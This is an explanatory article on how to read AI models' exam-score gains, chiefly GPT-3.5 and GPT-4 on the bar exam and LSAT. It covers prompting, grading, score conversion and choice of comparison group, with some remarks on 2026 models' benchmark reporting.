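# How to read a jump in a chatbot's exam scores, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the models of 2026

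## What was reported, and on which exam

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models: programs that learn, from very large amounts of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. The American company OpenAI makes both. On 14 March 2023, the day it launched GPT-4, OpenAI published the new model's scores on a long list of exams written for people, with GPT-3.5's scores beside them. Two of those exams belong to the legal profession. Americans sit the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) before law school and, in many states, the Uniform Bar Exam after it, to get a licence to practise. The results for the two, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), were these:

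| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213, about the 10th percentile | 298, about the 90th percentile |
| LSAT (120 to 180) | 149, about the 40th percentile | 163, about the 88th percentile |

A percentile is the share of a specified group of test takers who scored lower. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored higher than about nine in ten bar candidates, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than about one in ten.

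That rise from the 10th percentile to the 90th became the best-known number of the launch. It was on the bar exam, but people often attribute it to the LSAT. The two exams are easy to confuse because both concern law, they are in neighbouring rows of OpenAI's table, and GPT-4's percentiles on them are almost the same. But GPT-3.5 was already a little below the 50th percentile on the LSAT, so the jump there was much smaller. An article from the research institute RTI mistakenly attributed the two percentiles to the multiple-choice part of the bar exam alone, and misnamed the older model GPT 3.0.

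Swapping the exams changes the size of the claim. The bar exam gain was 80 percentile points and the LSAT gain 48, so anyone who puts the bar exam's figures on the LSAT overstates the LSAT gain by about two thirds. Martinez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, found the bar exam result startling for this very reason: the gain there far exceeded the gain on any other test, including the LSAT, where Martinez puts it at 40 points. (A version of GPT-4 that read only text, as GPT-3.5 did, scored 161 on the LSAT, about the 83rd percentile, which would make the gain 43.)

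### The two models

ChatGPT is a chat service in which a language model replies to users' requests. OpenAI opened it to the public in November 2022 with GPT-3.5 as the model. In March 2023, it gave subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, access to GPT-4, according to the Semafor news article *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English, and other exams* (Capelouto, 2023). "ChatGPT" in a headline from that spring can therefore mean either model. In its own exam tests, OpenAI used a snapshot of ChatGPT, a copy of the model saved at one moment, to represent GPT-3.5.

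People often call a company's successive major versions "generations." The research group Epoch AI compares models this way, looking at the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By that count, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is less than a full generation. But companies choose their own version numbers, so a generation isn't a set gain in ability or a set length of time.

### The two exams

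Most American law schools ask applicants for an LSAT score. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) runs the exam, which requires no knowledge of law. LSAC's *Types of LSAT Questions* describes four 35-minute sections of multiple-choice questions. Some questions ask candidates to analyse, evaluate or complete a short argument, and others ask them to understand a long, difficult passage. Three sections count towards the score, and LSAC uses the other to try out new questions. Candidates also write an argumentative essay, which goes to law schools without a score.

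The LSAT now has two scored sections of logical reasoning and one of reading comprehension, according to *What's in the LSAT?* on LawHub, LSAC's preparation site. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, the exam also had an analytical reasoning section, made up of four "logic games" with four to seven questions each. LSAC dropped that section from August 2024, according to College Raptor's *What Is A Good LSAT Score Range For Law School?*, which gives an estimate that the games had made up about 31% of the score. LSAT results from early 2023 and 2025 may therefore rest on rather different questions, even though both use the same 120-to-180 scale.

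The bar exam comes at the end of legal training. Bommarito and Katz (2022) write in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that most states require at least seven years of education after secondary school, including three in law school, and that most candidates then spend weeks or months preparing for the exam. About one in five still fail at the first attempt. The same percentile means something different on the bar exam than on the LSAT, because nearly all the people GPT-4 supposedly outscored on the bar exam had already finished law school, while LSAT takers include applicants whom no law school will accept.

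States that use the Uniform Bar Exam all set the same papers, and their purpose, in the account that The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* gives, is to test the knowledge and skills every lawyer should have before getting a licence. There are three parts:

- The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as contracts, evidence and criminal law, and carries 50% of the weight.
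- The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) asks for written answers to legal problems and carries 30%.
- The Multistate Performance Test (MPT) carries 20%. Candidates have three hours for two practical tasks that a beginning lawyer should be able to do, and graders mark each task from 0 to 6, as the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)* sets out.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) scores the multiple-choice part. Each state grades the essays and practical tasks and sets its own pass mark. In 2018 the pass marks ranged from 260, in Alabama and four other states, to 280, in Alaska. GPT-3.5's score of 213 would have fallen short of every state's mark, and GPT-4's 298 would have passed them all. A pass is in some ways easier to interpret than a percentile, because it depends on a fixed mark and not on who else took the exam.

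An answer key determines an LSAT score, but half of a bar exam score depends on a person judging how good the essays and memoranda are.

### Raw scores, scaled scores, percentiles and benchmarks

A raw score is the number or share of questions a test taker gets right. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a human average of 68%, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Bommarito and Katz had measured GPT-3.5 at 50.3% on a practice version. A rise from about half the questions right to about three quarters is large, but it sounds much less dramatic than a move from the bottom tenth of test takers to the top tenth.

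Raw scores from different editions of an exam are hard to compare because some editions are harder. Examiners correct for this by converting the raw score to a scaled score. *LSAT Scoring*, a guide from the test-preparation firm Manhattan Review, gives the example of a candidate who may need 85 right answers out of 101 to get 165 on one LSAT but only 83 on another. NCBE makes the same kind of adjustment, which it calls equating, to the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. Because the adjustment depends on the edition, NCBE explains, nobody can know in advance how many right answers a given scaled score will require.

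A percentile then gives the share of a comparison group that scored below a given scaled score. According to LSAC's *LSAT Scoring*, that group is everyone who took the test in the previous three testing years. GPT-4's 163 was at about the 88th percentile, so about 88% of those people scored below 163. If LSAC used a stronger group, the same 163 would have a lower percentile.

The same gain in points can also raise a percentile by different amounts, depending on the starting score. Most people score near the middle, so a few extra points there move a candidate past many others, while the same few points near the top move a candidate past very few. Manhattan Review gives the median LSAT score as between 151 and 152, with about 90% of candidates at 164 or below and a score of 170 in the 97th percentile. GPT-3.5 scored 149, close to the median. GPT-4 scored 163, and that 14-point gain covered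 most of the range where scores are concentrated. Another 14 points could have added at most 12 percentile points.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. OpenAI reported results on one called MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Exams can also serve as benchmarks, and they come with a record of how thousands of people did, so a model can be ranked against those people, as in headlines about "the top 10%".

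### How the claim travelled

OpenAI worded the claim differently in different places. The abstract of its technical report puts GPT-4's result on a simulated bar exam "around the top 10%", while in the introduction the score "falls in the top 10%". The launch announcement, which insideHPC's *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023) quoted, put GPT-4 around the top 10 percent and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 percent. The announcement also described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", a qualification that others tended to leave out when they repeated the number.

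According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*, a separate paper on the bar exam came out as part of the same launch. Katz and Bommarito wrote it with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of the legal AI company Casetext. They put GPT-4's score at 297 and OpenAI put it at 298, which is why accounts differ. Illinois Tech, Katz's university, called the result "an enormous leap for machine learning" in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). Sloan wrote for Reuters that AI could now outperform most law school graduates on the exam.

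Some retellings claimed much more than the evidence supported. BestColleges' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 is Here. It’s Passing More Exams* had the figures right but listed "becoming a licensed practitioner of law" among GPT-4's accomplishments. No state had licensed it, and passing an exam is only one condition of a licence. Others were more careful. A Gulf News columnist who had watched GPT-4 solve LSAT logic questions distinguished the LSAT from the bar exam and warned that the performance did not make AI as smart as a lawyer.

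Writers soon treated the number as evidence of how fast chatbots were improving. InsideHook's *GPT-4 Is Acing Almost Every Higher-Learning Exam* took the two bar exam results to mean that the model was "learning exponentially", but two results can't distinguish exponential growth from linear growth. A writer at the legal news site JD Supra wrote that GPT-4 had passed less than three months after ChatGPT failed, and took this as a sign of how much progress had been made in a short time. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog that Reason hosts, focused on a forecast that Katz and Bommarito had made in December 2022. They had written that a model might pass within 0 to 18 months, and the low end proved accurate. The JD Supra and Volokh accounts both rely on the dates when results were published, which don't show when OpenAI built the models.

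The LSAT figures have been used in a similar way. In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, opened a post on OpenAI's new model o1 with them. *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024) names the right exam and gives the right percentiles: about the 40th for OpenAI's top model of 2022, about the 88th for its top model of 2023, and the 98th or 99th for o1 a year later. The last figure is the group's own estimate from the share of questions o1 got right. From this series and o1's gains in mathematics, physics and programming, the group infers a "relentless pace" of progress and asks Congress to redouble its work on AI safety legislation. Three percentiles are little evidence for so broad a claim, even alongside the other gains. The LSAT can also register almost no progress beyond the 99th percentile, however much the models improve.

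Lawyers and journalists still judge new models by law exams. In July 2026 the ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* covered a University of Maryland study that used a third kind of exam, the finals law professors set for their own students. OpenAI's o3 had earned grades from A+ to B on these exams a year earlier, and its successor GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better.

### Four claims in one sentence

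The statement that GPT-4 rose from the bottom tenth to the top tenth in a few months combines four claims, and some can be true while others are false.

The sentence implies that the scores and percentiles are right. Martinez disputes the 90th percentile, but GPT-4 could rank well below it and still have scored far higher than GPT-3.5. The claim that the model improved depends instead on a fair comparison. If the testers gave one model better instructions, or if one model's training data included more of the questions, part of the gap between 213 and 298 would come from the instructions or from memorization.

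Even if the improvement on the bar exam was real, it might be mainly an improvement at bar exams. The same two models gained 80 percentile points on one law exam and 48 on the other, which is a reason not to treat either number as the size of a general gain. Calling the gain fast would also require a date for each model and, because equal differences in percentile don't represent equal amounts of progress, a different scale.

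The first things to check are how the testers obtained each score, whom they compared the model with, how far chance and the choice of exam could have raised it, and whether the model had seen the questions. They come in this order because a mistake in one would undermine the checks after it. After that, it makes sense to ask how much time really passed between the models, whether the gain was general and fast, and whether it shows up in professional work.

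## Checking how each score was obtained

To test a chatbot on an exam, someone has to find the questions, turn them into text, write the instructions, pick out the chatbot's answers and grade them. OpenAI did this itself for the LSAT and most of the other exams in its table. For the Uniform Bar Exam, it relied on collaborators at Casetext and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. The two law results therefore come from different procedures, which may partly explain why the gains differ so much.

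In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on only the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. For the paper that came out with GPT-4, Katz and colleagues gave the whole exam to GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Casetext had a commercial interest in the outcome because, as LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported, Casetext's newly launched legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4. That interest makes an outside replication more valuable, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

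### Obtaining the questions

OpenAI used the most recent official past exams it could find publicly, or practice exams from study books it had bought. It obtained most multiple-choice sections in pairs. Staff adjusted their method on one exam in each pair, then ran the model once on the other and reported that score. This guards against the common practice of inflating a result by trying many methods on a single exam and publishing the best score.

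Bommarito and Katz had no such second exam. They gave GPT-3.5 their practice exam 107 times, with seven kinds of prompt and various settings, and their headline figure of 50.3% comes from the best combination. In the later study, Katz and colleagues used a newer practice exam and averaged over all their prompts and settings, and the same model scored 45.1%. Its averages in the earlier study were between 42% and 46%, so it had not become worse. GPT-4's 75.7% is also an average and should be compared with the 45.1%, which gives a gap of about 31 percentage points. Comparing it with the 50.3% reduces the gap to about 25.

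Katz and colleagues took their essay questions and practical tasks from the July 2022 bar exam, but their multiple-choice questions came from a practice exam that NCBE sells. The ABA Journal reported that GPT-4 had taken every section of the July 2022 exam, which is true only of the written half.

Later researchers have sometimes compared scores from different sets of questions. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 75.0% on questions from an NCBE sample booklet. It compares this with GPT-4's 75.7% on the full practice exam and concludes that the two models perform comparably. They may, but these two scores aren't enough to establish that if the booklet is easier or harder than the practice exam.

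### Writing the prompt

A prompt is the text a model receives, including the question and any instructions. For multiple-choice exams such as the LSAT, OpenAI used few-shot prompting, which means it put several example questions, with correct answers and good explanations, before each exam question. It also had the model write an explanation before choosing an answer. The bar exam team gave no examples and told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices. In some runs, they also asked for reasons.

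Martinez, whose doubts about the 90th percentile belong to the next check, also measured how much the prompt could matter. The first step was to repeat the original multiple-choice test, with 50 runs in place of 18. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, against the original 75.7%, so that part of the result holds up very well. Martinez then tried two new prompts, with five runs each:

| Prompt | Correct answers | Approximate scaled score |
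|---|---|---|
| "Please answer the following question", and nothing more | 70.9% | 150 |
| Detailed instructions with several worked examples | 79.5% | 164 |

With the same model and exam, changing the prompt moved the scaled score by about 14 points. Katz and colleagues scored ChatGPT at 116 on this part of the exam and GPT-4 at 157, a gap of 41. Giving the older model the bare prompt and the newer one the detailed prompt would probably create only about a third of such a gap, though Martinez tried these prompts only on GPT-4, and an older model might respond differently. Katz and colleagues tested both models with the same set-up, so differences in prompting are unlikely to explain much of their result. Such differences are a bigger worry when the two scores come from different studies.

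For the written half, the team gave the models one subquestion at a time, lightly reworded into a full sentence, because both models gave more detailed answers that way. Human candidates get the whole question at once. Both models had this help, so it weakens the comparison with people more than the comparison between models.

### Choosing the settings and the model version

Testers also choose a temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The choice matters little here. Bommarito and Katz got average scores between 49.8% and 50.2% at three temperatures from 0 to 1, and Martinez found no significant effect for GPT-4.

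The exact version of the model deserves more attention, because "GPT-3.5" was the name of a family. Bommarito and Katz tested a member called text-davinci-003, available to programmers through OpenAI's paid interface. The later paper also uses "GPT-3.5" for that model and lists ChatGPT in a separate column, with 49.2% on the multiple-choice part. But the score of 213 that OpenAI lists for GPT-3.5 on the whole exam is the paper's total for ChatGPT.

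The ChatGPT tested also differed from the public version. Each practical task was more than 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text), but public ChatGPT could handle only 4,096, so OpenAI lent the team a version with twice the capacity. Without it, the older model could not have read either task in full, and the jump would have looked larger for a reason that had little to do with legal skill. The bar exam study also used an early version of GPT-4. In its own tests, OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from 1 March 2023 for multiple-choice questions and an unfinished one from 23 February for free-response questions.

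Versions of the same model can get noticeably different scores on a single exam. GPT-4 got 67% of the LSAT questions right before OpenAI trained it on human feedback and 72% afterwards, although its average across all the exams hardly changed.

Images cause a further mismatch, because GPT-3.5 could read only text. When a multiple-choice question included a picture, OpenAI gave text-only models an "IMAGE" tag with a meaningless filename. On the statistics exam, a common wrong answer was that nobody could solve the problem without the graph. OpenAI therefore treats the text-only scores as a lower bound. The effect can be large. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, GPT-3.5 scored 147, GPT-4 without images 157, and GPT-4 with images 163. The gain is 10 points if both models read only text and 16 if GPT-4 also sees the pictures. The 16-point gain is more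 useful to someone who wants to know how much better the new product is, but the 10-point gain better measures how much the model improved at the same task.

### Extracting the answers

A model may answer a multiple-choice question in several sentences, so the tester needs a rule for finding the letter it chose. For most GPT-4 runs, including the LSAT, OpenAI took the letter directly from the model's explanation. For GPT-3.5, it gave the explanation back to the model and had it pick a letter. OpenAI says the difference came from mismatched code that it noticed only after the tests, and believes the effect was minimal. That is plausible, but OpenAI published no figures to support it.

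A strict scoring rule can cost a model marks for correct answers. Bommarito and Katz found that fewer than 1% of GPT-3.5's replies strayed from the format they had requested, for example with "My first choice is (D)", and they wrote extra rules to catch these. A small test from 2026 shows what can happen without such rules. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the programmer 3h4x gave two Anthropic models 30 short tasks and told them to reply with only the answer. The older model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed eight, but four of those answers were correct once 3h4x deleted a stray opening line. The newer model, Claude Fable 5, never added any extra text. Under the strict rule, four tasks' worth of the gap between the models therefore came from formatting. Following a format has some value in a program that passes answers to other software, but a law exam isn't meant to test it.

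### Grading the essays

The 2023 study is weakest on the written half of the bar exam. Two of its authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, read the answers together and agreed on marks out of 6. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the practical tasks, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 and 2.8 respectively.

Martinez objects that Katz and colleagues graded the models' answers very differently from the way states do. State graders use a detailed points sheet for each question, while Katz and colleagues report no rubric. They compared the models' answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, which the state's examiners describe as successful answers by people who passed, neither average nor necessarily perfect. Maryland doesn't publish the marks those answers received, so it is hard to say what mark an equally good answer should get.

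Official graders also train before they start, by marking the same 30 essays without knowing who wrote them and comparing results until they agree. The two authors knew the law but report no training in bar exam grading, and they didn't grade blind. They sent blinded samples to other lawyers, who gave the same marks or higher, but those lawyers also seem to have worked without a rubric.

Katz and colleagues concede that they could not reproduce the official grading process, but say they debated each mark, leaned towards lower ones, checked them with outsiders and put every answer online for readers to judge. They claim only that their errors are unlikely to be large enough to turn the pass into a fail. Martinez accepts this, since the score of 298 is 28 points above the 270 that most states using the exam require.

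The size of the jump is less certain than the pass. Of the 84 points between the two models' totals, 41 came from multiple choice and 43 from the written half. So about half the improvement depends on the judgement of two graders who, as far as they report, knew which model had written each answer. They did find real differences. On a question about expert witnesses, for instance, ChatGPT missed one of the four requirements in the relevant rule and strayed into another rule, while GPT-4 covered all four. Even if the graders were so generous to GPT-4 that the true written gap was half as large, the total gain would still be about 62 points, which is a big improvement.

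### Converting to a scaled score

The bar exam figures seem to use simple proportion for the written half. A mark of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and GPT-4 received 84 of the 120 essay points, also 70%. States instead scale the written marks to the multiple-choice results, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how other candidates did. The multiple-choice conversion is also approximate, because a practice exam has no official conversion for a model's run. Martinez used a chart based on NCBE data.

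OpenAI converted the scores for each exam with whatever approximation it could find. For the GRE, it multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130. For the SAT, the American college admission test, it used a conversion chart from a test-preparation site. It doesn't explain how it converted LSAT scores. A difference of one or two scaled points between models may therefore come from the conversion. The mismatch between 297 and 298 on the bar exam is that small, and it is in the multiple-choice part.

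### Effort, tools and repeated attempts

Many current models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Testers in 2026 can often also choose how much of this a model does, through a setting developers call "effort". When OpenAI ran its multiple-choice exams in 2023, its sample prompt capped each explanation at 512 tokens. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an outside evaluation, lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens, 250 times as many, with effort at "max".

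The effort setting can change a score more than any of the prompts Martinez tested. Anthropic published a long technical report, or system card, with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to a summary of it by Digital Applied (2026), the model scored about 11.5% on a set of hard programming tasks at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed at 5 to 6% at every setting. Comparing the two models at low effort would therefore show a much smaller lead for Claude Fable 5 than comparing them at high effort, though both comparisons would be accurate.

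A model doesn't always score best at its highest effort setting. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) two days after publication to say that Fable 5 had done best on a test called Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not at "max", as first printed. Few readers could have noticed the mistake, but another laboratory would need the correct setting to repeat the result.

Model reports now usually state such conditions, but not always in a way that lets readers compare rival models. According to Digital Applied, most of the programming scores in the system card are averages of five trials at maximum effort, while Anthropic copied its competitors' figures from their own reports without rerunning the tests. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports the models' scores on a software test with margins of error. It labels Opus 4.8 "High", Opus 4.7 "Max" and GPT-5.5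 "xHigh", but gives no label for Fable 5. These differences in labels probably can't account for a 20-point lead, but a reader could conclude very little from a lead of three points.

Repeated attempts can also raise a score. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each problem on an exam. Its average score over five attempts will be around 50%. If the tester instead gives credit for any problem solved at least once in the five attempts, and the attempts are independent, the score rises to about 97%. Either score is legitimate if the report states the scoring rule, but only the average resembles a person's score from sitting the exam once.

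Scores also depend on the grading rule and on whether the model had tools, such as web search or a program for running code. In Hacker News' *System Card* discussion thread, a reader's digest of the same system card gives two scores for Claude Mythos 5 on a legal benchmark. The model met every requirement on 16.91% of the tasks, and on average it met 92.0% of a task's requirements. On another test, the digest lists Fable 5 at 29.8% under a strict rule and Mythos 5 at 87.6% with tools and a lenient rule. According to the thread, the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but someone who saw only the percentages might mistake the gap for a leap between generations.

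Those safeguards also complicate the scores, because they divert some of Fable 5's requests to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of all tasks, but 17.6% of the diverted ones. The overall score combines results from both models, so it fairly describes what customers get but is a poor measure of what Fable 5 can do by itself.

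Testers can't remove all these differences by going back to the settings of 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's advice to developers that in Fable 5 "thinking is always on". Testers can lower the effort, but they can't make the model give short answers without reasoning, as older models did. A comparison between GPT-3.5 and a model of 2026 will therefore nearly always include the gain from reasoning at length, and the tester should say so.

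### When the exam itself changes

Even under identical test conditions, two scores may not be comparable if the exam changed between them, as the LSAT did when it dropped its logic games. According to Krinsky's *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*, the change followed from a 2019 settlement between LSAC and two blind people, who argued that the games put them at a disadvantage because they could not draw diagrams. LSAC rescored the results of 218,243 test takers with and without the games. The mean was 150.82 with them and 150.83 without, and most individual scores moved by a point or less.

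That is good evidence that the change made little difference to people, but it may not hold for language models, whose strengths can be distributed very differently from a person's. A model that was poor at the games and good at everything else would have scored higher once they were removed, even if it hadn't improved. OpenAI published one LSAT score per model and no breakdown by section, so nobody can work out from its table what GPT-4 would have scored on the new format. However, LSAC has reissued official practice tests in the new format (*Redesigned Official LSAT PrepTests Available Now*), so a tester with access to both models can give them the same one.

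The bar exam that GPT-4 took is being replaced by the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions completed the first sitting in July 2026. NCBE plans to hold the last sitting of the old exam in February 2028. The new exam has a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate results for multiple choice and writing, and most jurisdictions have set the pass mark between 610 and 620. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability* warns against comparing these scores directly with those from the old exam, so a future model's score of 640 would not by itself show whether models had improved since GPT-4 scored 298.

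It will also be harder to test a model on the new exam as Katz and colleagues did on the old one. NCBE gives human graders detailed, uniform rubrics, which the 2023 study lacked, but it is not releasing the written questions from July 2026. Testers will have to use sample questions or get the examiners to cooperate.

### A checklist for two scores

No two scores will match on every point below. A mismatch matters only if it could plausibly account for the gap. If a report omits one of these points, a small gap is not worth interpreting.

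1. Did both models answer the same questions, in the same exam format, and did the tester develop the method on other questions?
2. Did both get the same instructions and the same number of worked examples?
3. Which version of each model took the test, and could it see the images, use tools or hand requests to another model?
4. How much reasoning did the tester allow, and is the score a single attempt, an average or the best of several?
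5. Did an answer in the wrong format count as a wrong answer?
6. Who graded the written answers, with what rubric, and did the graders know which model had written them?
7. Did both raw scores go through the same conversion?

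## Choosing whom the model is compared with

Even if GPT-4 really earned its 298 points on the bar exam and GPT-3.5 its 213, turning either score into a percentile requires choosing a group of people to rank it against. OpenAI never named the group it used. It cited score distributions for the SAT, the GRE and several other exams, but none for the bar exam or the LSAT.

The bar exam percentiles probably come from a footnote in the draft paper that Katz and colleagues released with GPT-4. They looked up both models' scores in a chart from a recent sitting, which put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile and ChatGPT below the 10th. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart covered people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019. It was an awkward source, but the researchers had little else because NCBE did not then publish score distributions for the Uniform Bar Exam.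 Illinois had published charts for its own, similar exam, but stopped when it adopted the uniform one in July 2019.

### February and July candidates

States hold the bar exam every February and July. Most law graduates take it in July, and many who fail try again in February. NCBE (2025) estimated that about 77% of the people who took the multiple-choice part in July 2025 were taking it for the first time. In February 2025, about 71% had probably taken it before, according to Above the Law's *February Bar Exam MBE Score Sinks to All Time Record Low Again* (2025). Repeaters score lower on average, so the same score ranks higher in February. Reuters reported that 68% of test takers in Illinois passed a recent July exam and 43% passed a recent February one.

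Martinez ranked both models against four groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, written half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 2nd | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 0 | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

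The Illinois figures come from the state's charts, and the others from a curve that Martinez fitted to national data. Compared with people who passed, Martinez puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile in the abstract but at the 45th in the results. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Martinez's table lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, and repeating the calculation for GPT-4's score of 298 gives about 45.

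GPT-4's performance was uneven, which its overall rank doesn't show. Among first-timers, it did better than about four in five on multiple choice but worse than most on the written half. The 15th percentile among people who passed is a rough figure because Martinez got it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, half the usual pass mark of 270. This assumes that nobody could make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers, which Martinez concedes is implausible. The written score also depends on the disputed grading. Martinez estimates that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer on the written half, it would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th.

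GPT-3.5's reported percentile also needs correcting. Its score of 213 was at about the 2nd percentile even among the February candidates. The reported 10th percentile matches its rank on the multiple-choice part alone, though it could also be a loose paraphrase of the footnote's "below the 10th". If both whole-exam scores are ranked against the February group, the rise is from the 2nd percentile to the 90th, or 88 percentile points, compared with the 80 OpenAI reported. Among first-timers, the rise is from about the 2nd to the 62nd, or 60 points.

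Compared only with people who passed the bar exam, GPT-3.5 is at percentile zero, as would be any other model that scored below 270. This comparison is useful for ranking GPT-4 against new lawyers, but not for measuring how much a failing model has improved.

### Checking the estimates against official scores

Readers no longer have to rely on Illinois data, because The Bar Examiner has published national Uniform Bar Exam score distributions for 2023 and 2025. These give the percentage of candidates in each ten-point band, which is enough to estimate a percentile.

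In July 2025, by The Bar Examiner's figures, 51.3% of candidates scored below 290 and another 10.9% scored from 290 to 299. If scores are spread evenly within that band, a score of 298 beats about eight tenths of the people in it:

51.3 + 0.8 × 10.9 ≈ 60

GPT-4's score would therefore have been at about the 60th percentile in July 2025, about the 90th in February 2025, and about the 68th with both sittings combined. GPT-3.5's score of 213 would have been at about the 2nd percentile in July and the 6th in February.

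These figures support Martinez's main point, and they also show that the 90th percentile was sound for February candidates. The mistake was to call those candidates "test takers" without saying that they took the exam in February. In 2025, nearly three quarters of Uniform Bar Exam candidates took it in July.

Katz and Bommarito, who worked on the original study, stood by the 90th percentile. They told Reuters that it was conservative because they had thrown out some high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which by anecdotal accounts had set law students back.

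The first reason concerns whether GPT-4 deserved more than 298, but it doesn't justify ranking GPT-4 against February candidates. The second would matter if July candidates had become much weaker. If scores were as spread out as in July 2025, the average would have to be about 254 for 298 to reach the 90th percentile. The Bar Examiner reports July averages of 281.5 in 2022 and 285.5 in 2025, which are too far above 254 for the pandemic to account for the gap. Even the February average was never below 260 between 2021 and 2025.

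Katz, of Illinois Tech, and Bommarito also said they would clear up misunderstandings in the final version of the paper. In its abstract, Katz and colleagues give GPT-4's score and say it would pass in every state that uses the exam, but they don't mention a percentile.

Martinez thinks GPT-4 is best compared with people taking the exam for the first time or, for readers who want to know how it compares with actual lawyers, with people who passed. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martinez also advises caution because a candidate gains almost nothing by scoring far above the pass mark. Many people who scored below GPT-4's 298 might have beaten it if they had needed to. This is less of a problem on the LSAT, because a higher score can get an applicant into a better law school.

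The right comparison group depends on the purpose. An employer deciding whether to give a task to GPT-4 or a new lawyer would want to compare GPT-4 with people who passed the exam. Someone measuring progress between two models should compare both with the same group, which needs to include people who scored near each model.

### Points and percentiles on the bar exam

Martinez's estimate for first-timers takes a few steps to reproduce. Martinez assumes that their scores follow a normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape with most people near the average and few far from it. Two numbers define the curve, the mean (or average) and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean.

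NCBE had reported that first-time takers averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Because states scale the written half to match it, Martinez assumed the same average for both halves, which gives 287.6 for the whole exam.

No official source gave the standard deviation for first-timers, so Martinez inferred it from New York's pass mark of 266 and the share of first-timers there who failed. If, for illustration, 26% failed, the pass mark would be 0.64 standard deviations below the mean on a normal curve. The mean was 287.6, which is 21.6 points above the pass mark, so one standard deviation would be about 34 points. Working backwards from Martinez's 62nd percentile also gives about 34.

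The distance of any score from the mean, in standard deviations, is then:

z = (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

- For GPT-3.5, z = (213 − 287.6) ÷ 34 ≈ −2.2, and fewer than 2% of first-timers are below that point.
- For GPT-4, z = (298 − 287.6) ÷ 34 ≈ 0.3, and about 62% are below that point.

The gain of 85 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, is very large, and it doesn't depend on whether the models are compared with February or July test-takers. GPT-3.5 scored far below nearly every first-time test-taker, while GPT-4 scored slightly above the first-timers' average.

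Martinez's method combines a national average with the failure rate of a single state, whose first-timers may not be typical. It also assumes that scores follow a normal curve, which they do only approximately. In July 2025 the mean was 285.5 and the standard deviation 34.2, so a normal curve would put 298 at the 64th percentile. It was actually at about the 60th, because some very low scores pulled the mean down. If first-timers' scores are skewed in the same way, Martinez's estimate of the 62nd percentile is a few points too high, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

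The curve also explains why percentiles are a poor measure of improvement. These are Martinez's percentiles for three gains of exactly 30 points:

| Gain in score | Change in percentile among first-timers | Percentile points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 210 to 240 | 1st to 9th | 8 |
| 270 to 300 | 31st to 64th | 33 |
| 340 to 370 | 93rd to 99th | 6 |

Because most candidates score near the middle, the middle gain looks four times as large as the first and more than five times as large as the last.

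A model that improved by the same number of points every year would therefore seem to make little progress at first, then leap ahead, then slow down. A reader who saw only the percentiles might look for a breakthrough behind the leap and an obstacle behind the slowdown, though there was neither.

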